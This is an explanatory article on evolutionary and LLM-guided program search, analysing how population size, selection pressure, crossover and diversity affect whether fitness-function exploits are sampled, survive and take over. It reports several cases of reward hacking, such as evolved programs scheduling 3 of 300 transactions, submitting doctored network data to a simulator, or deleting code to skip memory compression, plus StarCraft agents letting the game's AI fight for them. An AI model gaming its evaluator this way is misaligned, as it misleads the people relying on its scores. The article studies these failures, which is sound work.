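# How population size, diversity maintenance and novelty search affect which fitness loopholes evolution finds

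## Evolutionary search and the loopholes it finds

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good solutions to a problem by breeding them. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, usually random ones. A candidate can be almost anything a computer can copy and alter, such as the dimensions of a lens, the wiring of a robot's controller or the text of a program. The algorithm scores each candidate (evaluation) and picks parents, favouring those that scored well (selection). It copies the parents with small changes (mutation), and in many versions it also combines pieces of two parents (crossover). The children join the population, some older candidates drop out, and the cycle repeats with the next generation. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare this to a breeder repeatedly mating the fastest horses.

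The evolutionary loop is decades old, but in its newest form a language model does the mutating. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made well known. The system picks a parent program, puts it into a prompt with a description of the problem, and asks the model for an edited version. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the result, and a database stores the new program and its score for the next round. A search may repeat this loop thousands of times. Selection works as it did in older versions of the loop, although the edits are much cleverer than random ones.

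### Goals, proxies and loopholes

The fitness function is the rule that assigns the scores, and it gives the search nearly all its information about what the designer wants. Suppose the goal is a robot that walks well. A computer can't measure "walks well", so the designer scores each robot by how far it travels before it falls. This distance is a proxy, a measurable score that the search receives in place of the goal. Robots that travel farther usually walk better, but problems arise when a robot can travel far without walking well.

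In an example from Lehman and colleagues' collection, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, on a broken sorting program. Their tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. The gap in the tests is a *loophole*. The evolved program is an *exploit*, a solution that uses a loophole to score well without meeting the goal. A repaired program that sorts would have been an *honest solution*. The *proxy error* is the amount by which a score overstates how well a solution meets the goal, and for the empty list it is as large as it can be.

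When a search finds an exploit even though intended solutions exist, the reason is often that the exploit is easier to build. In the early 1990s, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, scoring them on their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like wriggling, but tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, and some added a somersault to get a little further. A creature could score well this way just by being tall, without the matching body and controller that coordinated walking requires.

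### Four events

Stories about evolution "cheating" tend to treat four events as one. The search *samples* an exploit when a mutation or crossover first produces one. The exploit *survives* if it stays in the population long enough to have offspring, and it *takes over* if its descendants crowd out the rest. A person may *notice* it early, late or never.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 logged runs in which a language model evolved programs under three search methods. One of the five tasks was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The best program from one method, AdaEvolve, scored about five times as high as the best that the same model wrote without evolution, but it did so by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. The search found this exploit early and with little computation. In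 the worst run on that task, the 69 top-ranked programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. The evaluator accepted all of them. The researchers had to rerun programs and count the transactions to detect the exploit, after which AdaEvolve's fivefold advantage shrank to 2 per cent.

With the same language model and evaluator but a different search method, EvoX, all forty winning programs on this task scheduled every transaction. But on another task, planning low-cost data broadcasts across a network, EvoX's highest-scoring program used an exploit. The simulator calculated costs from the network data each program submitted, so a program could submit data that made its costs look lower. Re-running the program didn't expose this because the simulator repeated its mistake, so the researchers had to compare the submitted network with the real one. Two tasks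 are too few to show which differences between the methods mattered, but they give reason to doubt any general ranking of search methods by how often they produce exploits.

Exploration, meaning how widely a search ranges over possible solutions, can act on each of the four events separately.

Whether a search samples a loophole depends on how many candidates it tries and how far each lies from its parent. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using language models to improve computer systems, reports that gaming was more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only limited edits.

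Almost any selection rule will keep a finished exploit with a top score, but the exploit's incomplete ancestors may not survive. A search that keeps odd, low-scoring candidates gives those ancestors more time to evolve into the exploit.

Whether one program takes over the population depends on how strongly selection favours the leader and whether anything protects the others. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a legitimate solution was displaced this way. The evolved programs had to shrink a language model's working memory by choosing which entries to keep. In one long run, the leading program at step 1,073 was legitimate and scored about 91. By step 1,264 the leader scored about 96, exactly what the model scores with no shrinking. A mutation had deleted the few characters that shortened the list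 of entries, so the program kept them all. The search did not retain the legitimate program, and the researchers had to report it as a mid-run result.

A high-scoring exploit doesn't always ruin a search. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one exploit can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of a run meaningless. Their task was to pack 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of the radii, and the best legitimate total was about 2.636. With a strong model and no checking, exploits scored above ten billion. Yet those unchecked runs also produced legitimate packings as good as the best from the checked runs. These packings may have appeared before the exploits spread, or the system's separate subpopulations may have protected them, but the totals alone don't show which.

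Whether researchers notice a loophole depends on what they look at. A score of ten billion is obviously suspicious, but the loophole Peter Krcah's simulated jumpers found was harder to spot. Krcah, who built on Sims's work, scored each creature by how far its originally lowest block rose off the ground, and some creatures improved on earlier jumps nearly tenfold. Only watching them revealed that they were long poles with heavy heads, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air. A search for variety can make loopholes easier to notice by producing odd results that researchers want to inspect. In one such search, a six-legged robot walked on its elbows, and the researchers watched the video because they had thought the gait impossible.

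Maintaining diversity might make a search more likely to sample an exploit but make that exploit less likely to fill the population. A claim that a search method "games more" therefore needs to specify whether the method samples exploits more often or whether exploits fill its population more often.

### A toy problem

In a made-up problem, honest candidates improve through single changes that each add a little to the score, until they reach an honest peak at 80. An exploit elsewhere scores 100, but reaching it from any honest candidate requires several particular changes, *k* in all, to be present in the same candidate. A candidate with only some of them scores lower than it did before. The honest peak is worth 80 to the designer, so its proxy error is 0, while the exploit is worth nothing, so its proxy error is 100.

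A search that accepts only small improvements climbs to 80 and stops without reaching the loophole. Its designer sees a decent score and a legitimate solution, and may wrongly conclude that the fitness function is sound.

Low fitness around an exploit makes it harder to reach, but not impossible. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment with Avida, a system of self-copying programs, in which about half the populations evolved the most complex logical function available. In two cases, the successful line of descent passed through a mutation that cut fitness in half. The function was an intended solution, but evolution could reach an exploit through the same kind of temporary loss.

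Many real exploits are easier to reach than the one in the toy problem. The program that kept the whole memory was a single deletion away from a legitimate program (*k* = 1), and Poudel and colleagues had already seen the same deletion in two of four earlier runs. When *k* is 1, a search of any length is likely to find the exploit, and how it explores may hardly affect whether it does. How it explores might matter a great deal for exploits that are harder to reach, which the toy problem represents.

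### Two kinds of search, and the question

*Objective-driven* search may try many candidates and make large changes, but it selects only for a higher score on the proxy. In the toy problem, a candidate with two of the *k* changes scores lower than its parent, so the search is unlikely to keep it. The search finds the exploit only if all *k* changes appear together or a candidate with some of them survives by chance.

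*Diversity-driven* search also rewards candidates for being different from those already found, and in the extreme case it rewards only that. The designer hopes that unusual candidates will lead to good solutions that selecting for score alone would miss, but they could equally lead to an exploit. In practice, the distinction between score-driven and diversity-driven search is blurred. For example, OpenEvolve, the open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve that Poudel and colleagues used, selects for score but also keeps several subpopulations and a store of varied programs.

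More search (trying more candidates) or broader search (spending the same number of tries on more varied candidates) could produce more gaming or just different gaming. The argument for more gaming appears in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which points out that when a task description is even slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a single agent learns by trial and error from rewards, but the same pattern appears in the toy problem, where the weak search stops at 80 and the strong one reaches 100.

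The rival claim is that the way a search explores mainly determines *which* loopholes it finds. Oved and colleagues' results hint at this, since the methods that fell into loopholes differed between their two tasks. A third possibility is that the search method makes little difference either way, perhaps because some loopholes are wide enough for any method to find. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way* that quite different methods repeatedly find similar exploits. For instance, reinforcement learning later produced exploits much like Sims's falling towers.

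### Why the famous cases can't settle it

Most of what people know about evolved exploits comes from two collections of anecdotes. For the first, Lehman and colleagues sent an open call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The anecdotes come first-hand from more than 50 scientists involved in the work, who became co-authors. Some are about exploits, while others are about legitimate solutions that beat expectations or results that resemble biology.

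Dharna and colleagues published the sequel in August 2026. Its 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new and the rest from public sources, extend well beyond evolution to reinforcement learning and language models. It mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a system would misbehave. In one anecdote, agents learning to play the video game *StarCraft II* were earning rising rewards, and the researchers thought training was on course. When they watched the agents play, they found them running out of the area where they had control, at which point the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle for them.

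The collections are excellent evidence that such things happen and of how they happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often. The editors picked stories because they were surprising, and the second call asked for surprises "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also approached people whose stories they had already heard, for example over drinks at conferences. The collections therefore leave out runs where nothing odd occurred and exploits that no one noticed. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the prevalence of surprise to future work. Ordinary papers don't fill the gap, because researchers usually fix the bug and report only the final, successful experiment.

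Collected stories of exploits are even less reliable for comparing search methods. If two methods were each run 1,000 times, exploits might take over in 200 runs of the first and 20 runs of the second. If people looked only at the scores from the first method and spotted 5 per cent of its exploits, but watched the second method's results closely and spotted half, each method would produce ten stories. A collection would then show no difference between the methods, although exploits took over ten times as often with the first.

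*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that reliance on anecdote undid the research on teaching language to apes, because enthusiastic experimenters could pick striking moments out of a mass of recordings. It argues that much of the evidence for scheming by AI systems has the same weakness. Even a good informal report doesn't establish how often reward hacking occurs. For example, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, calls it "a frequent failure pattern" and quotes a user whose evolved program had redefined what the length of a list means, but doesn't give a rate.

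Ishibashi and colleagues report exploits as a share of candidates in the circle-packing task, using a separate language model to flag them. It flagged 7.8 per cent of the candidates from a stronger model, 16.6 per cent when that model also had access to a record of earlier attempts, and none from a weaker model. The weaker model produced only about 90 to 100 candidates per run, but at a rate of 7.8 per cent, about seven of those would still have been exploits. The figures come from two runs per set-up on one problem, and they depend on how the separate model classified exploits.

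## Population size and the chance of sampling a rare exploit

Suppose a search draws candidates completely at random, and each has the same small chance *p* of being a particular exploit. One candidate misses with chance 1 − p. If the draws are independent, *M* candidates all miss with chance (1 − p)^M, so the chance that the search samples the exploit at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^M

While *M* is well below 1/*p*, the chance of a hit is close to *p* times *M*, so doubling the number of candidates almost doubles it. The gains shrink as *M* grows further. Drawing 1/*p* candidates gives about a 63 per cent chance of a hit, and drawing three times as many gives about 95 per cent.

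If an exploit needs ten specific bits and the string's other bits don't matter, a random string has a 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of containing it. A random starting population of 100 therefore has about a 9 per cent chance of containing the exploit. The chance rises to about 62 per cent for a population of 1,000 and about 99 per cent for 5,000.

This arithmetic is the simplest argument that more search leads to more gaming. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates hardly changes the chance of finding an exploit that turns up in one random candidate in ten, because the first hundred almost certainly include it. But it greatly raises the chance of finding a one-in-a-thousand exploit. If a score has many loopholes, a bigger sample is therefore more likely to include rare exploits as well as common ones. It is also more likely to include rare honest solutions, and the formula doesn't show whether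 selection will keep those or the exploits.

### Why evolution's candidates aren't independent

Evolution draws only its first generation independently at random. Later candidates are altered copies of earlier ones, so their chance of being the exploit depends on how close their parents are to it. Suppose candidates are strings of 50 bits and mutation flips each bit with a chance of 1 in 50. If the parent differs from the exploit by one bit, about 1 child in 135 will be the exploit. If it differs by three bits, fewer than 1 in 300,000 will be.

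A small change makes the formula exact for any search. Let p₁ be the chance that the first candidate is the exploit, p₂ the chance that the second is, given that the first missed, and so on. The chance of at least one hit is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_M)

The chance of sampling a rare exploit changes during a run, depending on how the search explores. It rises when higher scores lead towards the exploit, as they did for Karl Sims's falling creatures, which gained a little speed from every bit of extra height. It can fall below that of a purely random draw when higher scores lead away from the exploit. Selection also makes candidates resemble one another, so a thousand children of one recent ancestor all explore from almost the same place.

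*M* counts every candidate the search evaluates, so a population of 100 that runs for 50 generations gets as many tries as a population of 5,000 that runs for one. Population size also sets how much variety the search starts with and influences how long that variety lasts.

It's also hard to estimate *p* from a finished run. In the circle-packing runs of Ishibashi and colleagues, exploits made up 7.8 per cent of a strong model's candidates. If each candidate independently had that chance of being an exploit, a set of ten would include an exploit more than half the time. But some of those exploits were probably edits of earlier ones, and if so, 7.8 per cent overstates the chance of finding the first.

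### Assembling an exploit from components

An exploit that needs 40 specific bits appears in about one random string in a trillion, so no realistic starting population contains it. Crossover can still assemble it from shorter pieces if, for example, the 40 bits fall into four groups of ten and each group raises the score on its own. The starting population then needs only one copy of each group, in any of its members. A population of 1,000 has about a 15 per cent chance of containing all four groups, and a population of 5,000 has about a 97 per cent chance. Crossover still has to combine the groups in one string.

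Theorists of genetic algorithms, the branch of evolutionary computation that relies most on crossover, call such a group a building block (here, a "component"). Their theory of population sizing starts from supply, the number of copies of a component in a random population. If a component needs *b* specific bits, a population of *N* members contains N/2^b copies on average (Lobo 2011, *Idealized Dynamic Population Sizing for Uniformly Scaled Problems*). Each extra bit doubles the population needed for the same supply.

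Selection then has to keep the copies, and it compares whole candidates. A candidate with the better version of one component can lose to a candidate with a worse version that happens to be stronger elsewhere. Goldberg, Deb and Clark (1992), in *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, treated everything outside the component as noise. For a score that adds up *m* equally important components, the chance that the better version wins a contest between two candidates is

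w = Φ( d / (σ√(2(m − 1))) )

Here *d* is the difference in score between the best version of the component and its closest rival, σ is the standard deviation of one component's contribution to the score, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. With 100 components, each worth one point or nothing with equal chance, *w* is about 0.56. A single contest is therefore little better than a coin toss, so the population has to be large enough to absorb many wrong decisions.

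Harik, Cantú-Paz, Goldberg and Miller combined supply and decisions in a single model in the late 1990s, using an old problem in probability called the gambler's ruin. A gambler bets one coin at a time until he is broke or has won everything on the table. In the population, the gambler's coins are the copies of the better version. Each contest adds a copy with chance *w* or removes one with chance 1 − w, and the game ends when no member has the better version or all *N* do. The chance that it wins the whole population is

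P = (1 − r^x₀) / (1 − r^N), where r = (1 − w)/w

and x₀ is the number of copies at the start, on average N/2^b. Lobo gives an example in which *w* is 0.51 and half the population starts with the better version. In a population of 10 it wins about 55 per cent of the time, and in a population of 1,000 it wins more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Choosing an acceptable chance of failure, α, and solving for the population size gives approximately

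N = −2^(b−1) · ln(α) · σ√(π(m − 1)) / d

(The logarithm of α is negative, so *N* comes out positive.)

The model leaves out mutation, assumes that crossover neither creates nor destroys components, and needs a score that adds up separate parts of about equal weight. Lobo warns that real problems rarely meet such conditions. The model has still done well in tests on both artificial and real-world problems, according to Cantú-Paz and Goldberg (2003), in *Are Multiple Runs of Genetic Algorithms Better than One?*

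In all of these formulas, the "better" version of a component is simply the one that adds more to the score. If an exploit's version scores slightly above the honest version, the theory describes how reliably a population converges on the exploit. Suppose a component needs four bits and the exploit's version wins 55 per cent of contests. The gambler's-ruin formula then gives these chances, with the last column treating the five components as independent:

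| Population size | Converges on the exploit's version of one component | Converges on all five components of an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47% | 2% |
| 100 | 71% | 19% |
| 200 | 92% | 65% |
| 400 | 99% | 97% |

In just over half of its runs, the population of 50 loses the exploit's version of a given component by chance and settles on another version, which may be the honest one. When the result is honest, it is only because the population was too small to follow the score accurately. For problems of this kind, a larger population is more likely to settle on the higher-scoring solution, whether that is an exploit or an honest one. It therefore increases gaming only where the score favours an exploit.

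In the sizing formula, the required population size is inversely proportional to *d*, so an exploit with a big advantage in score can win even in a small population. Evolution needs a larger population to converge reliably on an exploit that barely outscores the honest solution, or on one whose components each need many bits.

### Exploits behind a valley

Some exploits raise a candidate's score only when they are complete. In the toy problem of the previous section, a candidate with a few of the *k* required changes scored worse than one with none. Theorists study this kind of obstacle with the *jump function*, which Jansen and Wegener introduced. It gives a string of *n* bits a higher score the more ones it has, except that scores drop sharply just before the all-ones string. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, a string with 47 ones scores 50, one with 48 scores 2, one with 49 scores 1, and the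 all-ones string scores 53, the maximum. Theorists treat the all-ones string as the desired solution, but the mathematics is the same if it is an exploit and the strings with 47 ones are honest solutions.

The simplest evolutionary search keeps a single candidate, makes a mutated copy, and switches to the copy if it scores at least as well. It quickly reaches 47 ones, but to get any further, one mutation has to flip all three zeros and leave the other 47 bits alone. This has probability (1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n−k), or roughly 1 in e·n^k, where *e* is about 2.718. The search therefore needs about e·n^k evaluations on average, or some 340,000 in this example. If the exploit were one change away (*k* = 1), like the program of Poudel and colleagues that kept the whole memory, the search would need about 136 evaluations. For *k* = 4, it would need about 17 million.

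A larger population doesn't reduce this number of evaluations unless it uses crossover. Every honest string at the edge of the valley is *k* bits from the top, so a child has the same chance of reaching it whichever of them is its parent. Classic mutation-only algorithms need on the order of n^k evaluations (Opris and Antipov, 2026, *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*). Without crossover, a larger population helps only when a computer can run many evaluations in parallel.

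With crossover, a population can benefit from the fact that honest strings lack different bits. Suppose one parent has its zeros at positions 1, 2 and 3, and the other at positions 4, 5 and 6. If crossover takes each bit from either parent at random, the child gets a one at all six positions with a chance of 1 in 64. In general the chance is 1 in 4^k, however long the string, as Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024), in *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k*, explain. (The notation μ+1 means that a population of μ members gains one child at a time and then drops its worst member.)

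But a population has to contain such pairs, and selection and copying tend to make members alike. Jansen and Wegener proved that crossover could make the search far faster than mutation alone, but only if the algorithm used crossover so rarely that mutation had time to diversify the population first. In *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* (2016), Dang, Friedrich and colleagues analysed a search that uses crossover at every step. They proved that, with a population about as large as the string is long, the expected time grows no faster than n^(k−1) log n, which improves on mutation alone by a factor of about n/log n. Dirk Sudholt's survey *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives the bound for a population of any size *N* as n^k/N + n^(k−1) log N. Only the first term shrinks as the population grows, so the bound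 stops improving beyond roughly *n* members.

Dang and colleagues also analysed versions of the algorithm that keep members different from one another. With several of these, a population of two was enough to bring the bound down to n log n for any fixed *k*. So on the jump function, a tiny population kept diverse in this way has a better guarantee than a large one that isn't. These bounds are growth rates with unknown constant factors, so they can't be compared directly with the 340,000.

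Later proofs showed that ordinary populations keep more variety than early proofs had assumed. *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm* (2023) showed that variety on the jump function lasts for a time exponential in the population size, whereas earlier work had proved only a quadratic time. This improved the runtime guarantees, especially for small populations. Opris and colleagues studied a slight variant of the algorithm in which each crossover produces several children and only the best can join the population. They found that, with a large enough population, a constant share of crossovers combines parents that have no zeros in common.

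In 2026 Opris and Antipov had the algorithm favour the two most distant members as parents, and proved a bound of k·4^k·n·log n. They call the result surprising because theorists generally believed that crossover reduces variety or leaves it unchanged. In their algorithm, mutation occasionally produces a more distant pair, and crossover then creates more pairs at the same distance, so losing one pair no longer undoes the gain. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (Eremeev and Topchii, 2026) tightens the upper bounds on this problem for another algorithm that combines mutation with crossover.

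Whether this applies to a real exploit depends on what the honest solutions have in common. On the jump function, each string at the edge of the valley has nearly all the winning bits, and different strings lack different ones. In the toy problem, every honest candidate lacks the same *k* changes. Crossing two of them can't supply a change that neither has, so the search has to rely on mutation, however large or varied its honest population is. Variety would help there only if the population also kept some low-scoring candidates with part of the exploit.

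### Spending a fixed budget

A designer usually has a fixed number of evaluations and can use them on one large population, a small population that runs for many generations, or several separate runs (restarts) from new random starting points.

A small population has a slight advantage when the exploit lies behind a valley and the search doesn't use crossover. On the 50-bit jump function, 100,000 tries from the edge of the valley have about a 25 per cent chance of reaching the exploit, and a million tries have about a 95 per cent chance. With a budget of 100,000 evaluations, the chance therefore depends on how many are left after the climb to the edge, not on how many parents share them. A single lineage needs only some hundreds of evaluations for the climb. The upper bound that Opris and colleagues prove for a population includes a term proportional to its size times *n*, and for 1,000 members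 that product is 50,000. Each restart repeats the climb, but this takes few evaluations if the population is small.

A small population also does better when there is no fitness valley to cross. *Average Drift Analysis and Population Scalability* (2013) compares a single lineage with a population on functions with one peak. If both start from the same point and use only mutation, the population takes longer on average, whatever its size, because it uses some of its evaluations on children of less fit members. Evolution therefore doesn't need a large population to find an exploit at the top of a smooth slope, and a designer who cuts the population to avoid gaming may reach that exploit sooner.

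The comparison gives a different result for exploits that crossover assembles from components. Cantú-Paz and Goldberg used the gambler's-ruin model to compare one large run with up to eight smaller ones using the same total computation, then checked the predictions by experiment. One test problem counted the ones in a string of bits. The others joined 25 small *traps*, groups of three or four bits in which the score rises with the number of zeros but is highest when every bit is one. In most cases the single large run got more components right. The benefit of taking the best of several runs grows slowly with the number of runs, while splitting the population makes every run worse.

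Cantú-Paz and Goldberg found two exceptions, in which several runs could beat one. The first was when all the populations were tiny, but the solutions were then poor, and random search could beat the genetic algorithm. The second was near the point where a larger population no longer improves the result, because the extra members would add little to a single run. The advantage of several runs was greatest on short problems. These results assume no mutation and a score that adds up separate parts, and Cantú-Paz and Goldberg cite mixed results from elsewhere. In experiments by Sean Luke, for example, several short runs beat one long run on two problems out of three. In *Using Time Efficiently*, Goldberg suggests that the best division of effort depends partly on how unequally the parts of a problem contribute to the score.

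Restarts also affect which solutions the designer sees. If each run has a 5 per cent chance of ending in an exploit, the chance that at least one of 20 runs does so is about 64 per cent. When that happens, a designer who keeps only the highest-scoring result will usually keep the exploit. But on average 19 of every 20 runs end without an exploit, so a designer who looks at all the winners has other solutions to compare it with. Once an exploit has filled a single population, no such alternatives remain.

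### When a large population settles on the wrong peak

Larger populations can also make the highest-scoring solution harder to find. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2012), in *A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms*, built a problem called TrapZeros to show how. Its best solution is a string of all ones, with a lower peak at all zeros. Strings that begin with two zeros score fairly well from the start, while those that begin with two ones score worse until they have a long unbroken run of leading ones (about 50 in a string of 1,000 bits). After that, they score better than any string that begins with two zeros.

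In each generation of the algorithm, every member produces one mutated child, and the best half of parents and children survives. A random string has a 25 per cent chance of starting with two zeros. A population of one therefore has a 75 per cent chance of containing no such string, a population of ten has about a 6 per cent chance, and a population of 100 has practically none. Once the zeros group is present, its descendants displace the strings beginning with two ones before any of those strings can complete the run. Reaching the ones group from there would take many simultaneous changes.

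Chen and colleagues proved that, on one artificial problem, large populations almost never find the best solution in a reasonable time. Very small populations also fail often, but a manageable number of separate runs should include a success. The algorithm they studied had no crossover, which might have supplied the larger steps needed to escape a local optimum. They also cite earlier work by He and Yao in which using a population cut the running time on other problems from exponential to polynomial, so neither result shows how population size affects evolution in general.

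The implications of TrapZeros for gaming depend on which peak is the exploit. If the exploit is the string of all ones, a large population protects the designer, because the search settles on the honest peak at all zeros and never samples the exploit. If the exploit is the string of all zeros, a large population is almost certain to end there, while a set of small runs has a fair chance of finding an honest solution with a higher score. Keeping the highest-scoring result would help the designer in this second case, but in the first case it would select the exploit.

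A larger population can take far longer to find the best solution even when the score has no local optima. *Exponential Slowdown for Larger Populations* (Lengler and Zou, 2019) studies functions of bit strings in which turning any zero into a one always raises the score. With a low mutation rate, a single lineage reaches the maximum in a time only slightly more than proportional to the length of the string. For some of these functions, raising the population size from one to a larger constant makes the time exponential in that length.

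The slowdown happens when a few bits determine most of the score, and which bits those are changes as the search advances. A member that improves one of these bits outscores everyone else. For a while nearly all its descendants survive, even those with damage to less important bits, because they still outscore the older members. The next improvement often occurs in one of these damaged descendants, which passes the damage on. A single lineage has no such group of damaged descendants to breed from. If an exploit were the optimum of such a scoring function, a single lineage would soon reach it, but a larger population might never do so. Lengler and Zou concede that the functions are rather artificial. The effect also appears only far from the optimum, where improvements come quickly enough for damaged members to breed before selection removes them.

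## How selection spreads an exploit through a population

Suppose a search has just produced its first exploit, and the member that uses it has the highest score in a population of 1,000. Whether the exploit spreads, and how quickly, depends on *selection pressure*, which is how strongly the search favours better-scoring members as parents. Selection pressure is usually measured by *takeover time*, the number of generations a single best member takes to fill the population with copies of itself when there is no mutation or crossover. A shorter takeover time means stronger selection pressure.

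Many searches choose parents by tournament. They draw *s* members at random, make the best-scoring one a parent, and repeat until they have enough parents. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) explains that larger tournaments select more strongly.

Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, worked out the takeover time by following the share of the population that *isn't* the best member, here the honest share. An honest member wins a tournament only if all *s* contestants are honest. If the honest share is Q in one generation, it is therefore Q^s on average in the next. It starts at 1 − 1/N, and Goldberg and Deb count the takeover as complete when only one honest member is left, a share of 1/N. Solving for the number of generations gives

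t ≈ (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s

In a population of 1,000, an exploit takes about 13 generations to take over with tournaments of two and 4.5 with tournaments of seven. It is rare at first and then spreads suddenly. With tournaments of two, it makes up about 3 per cent of the population after five generations, 64 per cent after ten and 98 per cent after twelve. Even in a population of a million, tournaments of two spread it to everyone in only about 24 generations.

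### When the size of the score matters

A tournament's result depends only on which score is higher. If honest members score 80, an exploit that scores a million wins the same contests as one that scores 81. *Feedback Control of Turbulent Shear Flows by Genetic Programming* (2015) gives this as a reason to use tournaments, since it keeps one outstanding member from wiping out the population's variety too quickly.

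Ranking selection also ignores the size of the lead. It sorts the population by score and gives each member an expected number of copies based on its rank. In the strongest linear version, the best member gets two copies on average and the worst gets none. Goldberg and Deb showed that this version is equivalent on average to tournaments of two. Truncation selection draws parents at random from a top fraction of the population, such as the best half, so it too depends only on the order of the scores.

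Under proportionate selection, a member's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the population's total score. Goldberg and Deb's solution for this rule implies that each generation multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest members by the ratio of an exploit's score to an honest member's score. The table applies these results to one exploit among 999 honest members that each score 80.

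| Selection rule | Generations if the exploit scores 81 | If it scores 100 | If it scores 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournaments of two, or linear ranking | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Tournaments of seven | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Truncation to the best half | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Truncation to the best tenth | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Proportionate selection | about 1,100 | 62 | 2 |

Proportionate selection therefore spreads exploits with large proxy errors very quickly and those with a slight advantage very slowly. The million-point exploit would make up over 90 per cent of the population after one generation. Exploits like the circle packings that scored above ten billion would spread even faster. If the designer replaced each score with its logarithm, the million-point exploit would need about 12 generations to spread instead of two. This would not affect tournament or ranking selection, because the scores stay in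 the same order.

Members without the exploit rarely all have the same score, and this can further slow proportionate selection because some may score almost as much as the best member. When scores are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, Goldberg and Deb put the takeover time at roughly N ln N generations, or about 6,900 for a population of 1,000.

### Losing a new exploit by chance

These formulas describe averages, which can mislead when only one copy of the exploit exists. According to Rudolph's *On Takeover Times in Spatially Structured Populations*, Thomas Bäck pointed out that Goldberg and Deb's calculations assume that at least one copy of the best member always survives. With tournaments of two, a population of 1,000 needs 2,000 random draws to choose its parents. The chance that none of these draws picks the exploit is (1 − 1/1,000)^2,000, or about 13.5 per cent, and in that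 case it leaves no copies.

Motoki, in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, derived the chance that a member of any given rank leaves no copies in a generation. In a large population, about 43 per cent of members leave no copies with tournaments of two, and 67 per cent with tournaments of seven. Stronger selection loses more of the population but is less likely to lose a top-scoring exploit. With tournaments of seven, the best member's chance of leaving no copies is below 0.1 per cent.

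An exploit that gets through its first generation may have only one or two copies, and these can also die out. Mathematicians model such a family line as a branching process, in which each copy independently leaves a random number of further copies. Lehre and Yao (2010), in *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, used this approach to study evolutionary search. While an exploit is rare, each copy leaves *s* copies on average in tournaments of size *s*. The chance *q* that the whole line eventually dies out is then the smallest solution of

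q = e^(−s(1 − q))

For tournaments of two, *q* is about 20 per cent.

Mutation and crossover raise this figure because they stop some copies from working as exploits. If they break half the copies, tournaments of two leave one working copy per exploit on average, and in the branching model a line with that average always dies out. The table gives the chance for strings when mutation flips each bit with a chance of 1 in 50 and there is no crossover.

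| Specific bits the exploit needs | Copies that still work | Line dies out, tournaments of two | Line dies out, tournaments of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (copies never break) | 100% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 82% | 34% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 67% | 54% | 1% |
| 35 | 49% | always | 4% |

The error threshold is the mutation rate at which the best class of solutions dies out. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) derives it for a population of simple abstract computers that compete in pairs. Below the threshold, an exploit can spread without quite filling the population. With tournaments of two, the ten-bit exploit in the table would level off at about 78 per cent of the population, and the rest would be mostly its descendants, damaged by mutation.

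Selection pressure affects which exploits persist as well as how fast they spread. Weak selection tends to lose exploits that depend on many exact details and keep sturdier ones. An exploit that mutation produces repeatedly will probably become established eventually, as long as enough of its copies still work. If a search samples an exploit only once and loses that copy, the designer may never learn of the loophole.

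The rule for removing members also affects whether the best solution survives. Rudolph, in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, analysed searches that replace one member at a time. Under one rule, a copy of the better of two random members replaces a member chosen at random, which may be the only copy of the best solution. This rule loses the best solution in almost half of all runs. If the search instead removes the worse of two random members, it loses the best solution in about one run in 2,000 for a population of 1,000.

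### Elitism

Many searches avoid such losses through *elitism*, which means copying the best-scoring member (or several) unchanged into the next generation. An exploit with the top score then can't be lost to chance or mutation, so the search needs to find it only once. The search keeps producing children from the exploit until its descendants spread or something scores higher.

Elitism protects whichever solution scores highest on the proxy, so a leading legitimate solution loses this protection as soon as an exploit outscores it. Poudel and colleagues lost a legitimate program mid-run in a similar way. They could not tell from a single run whether evolution would reliably reach that kind of program again or had found it through one lucky lineage.

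A search without elitism can still return an exploit that has died out if the software separately records the highest-scoring solution so far. Losing the exploit by chance then affects only how the population evolves afterward.

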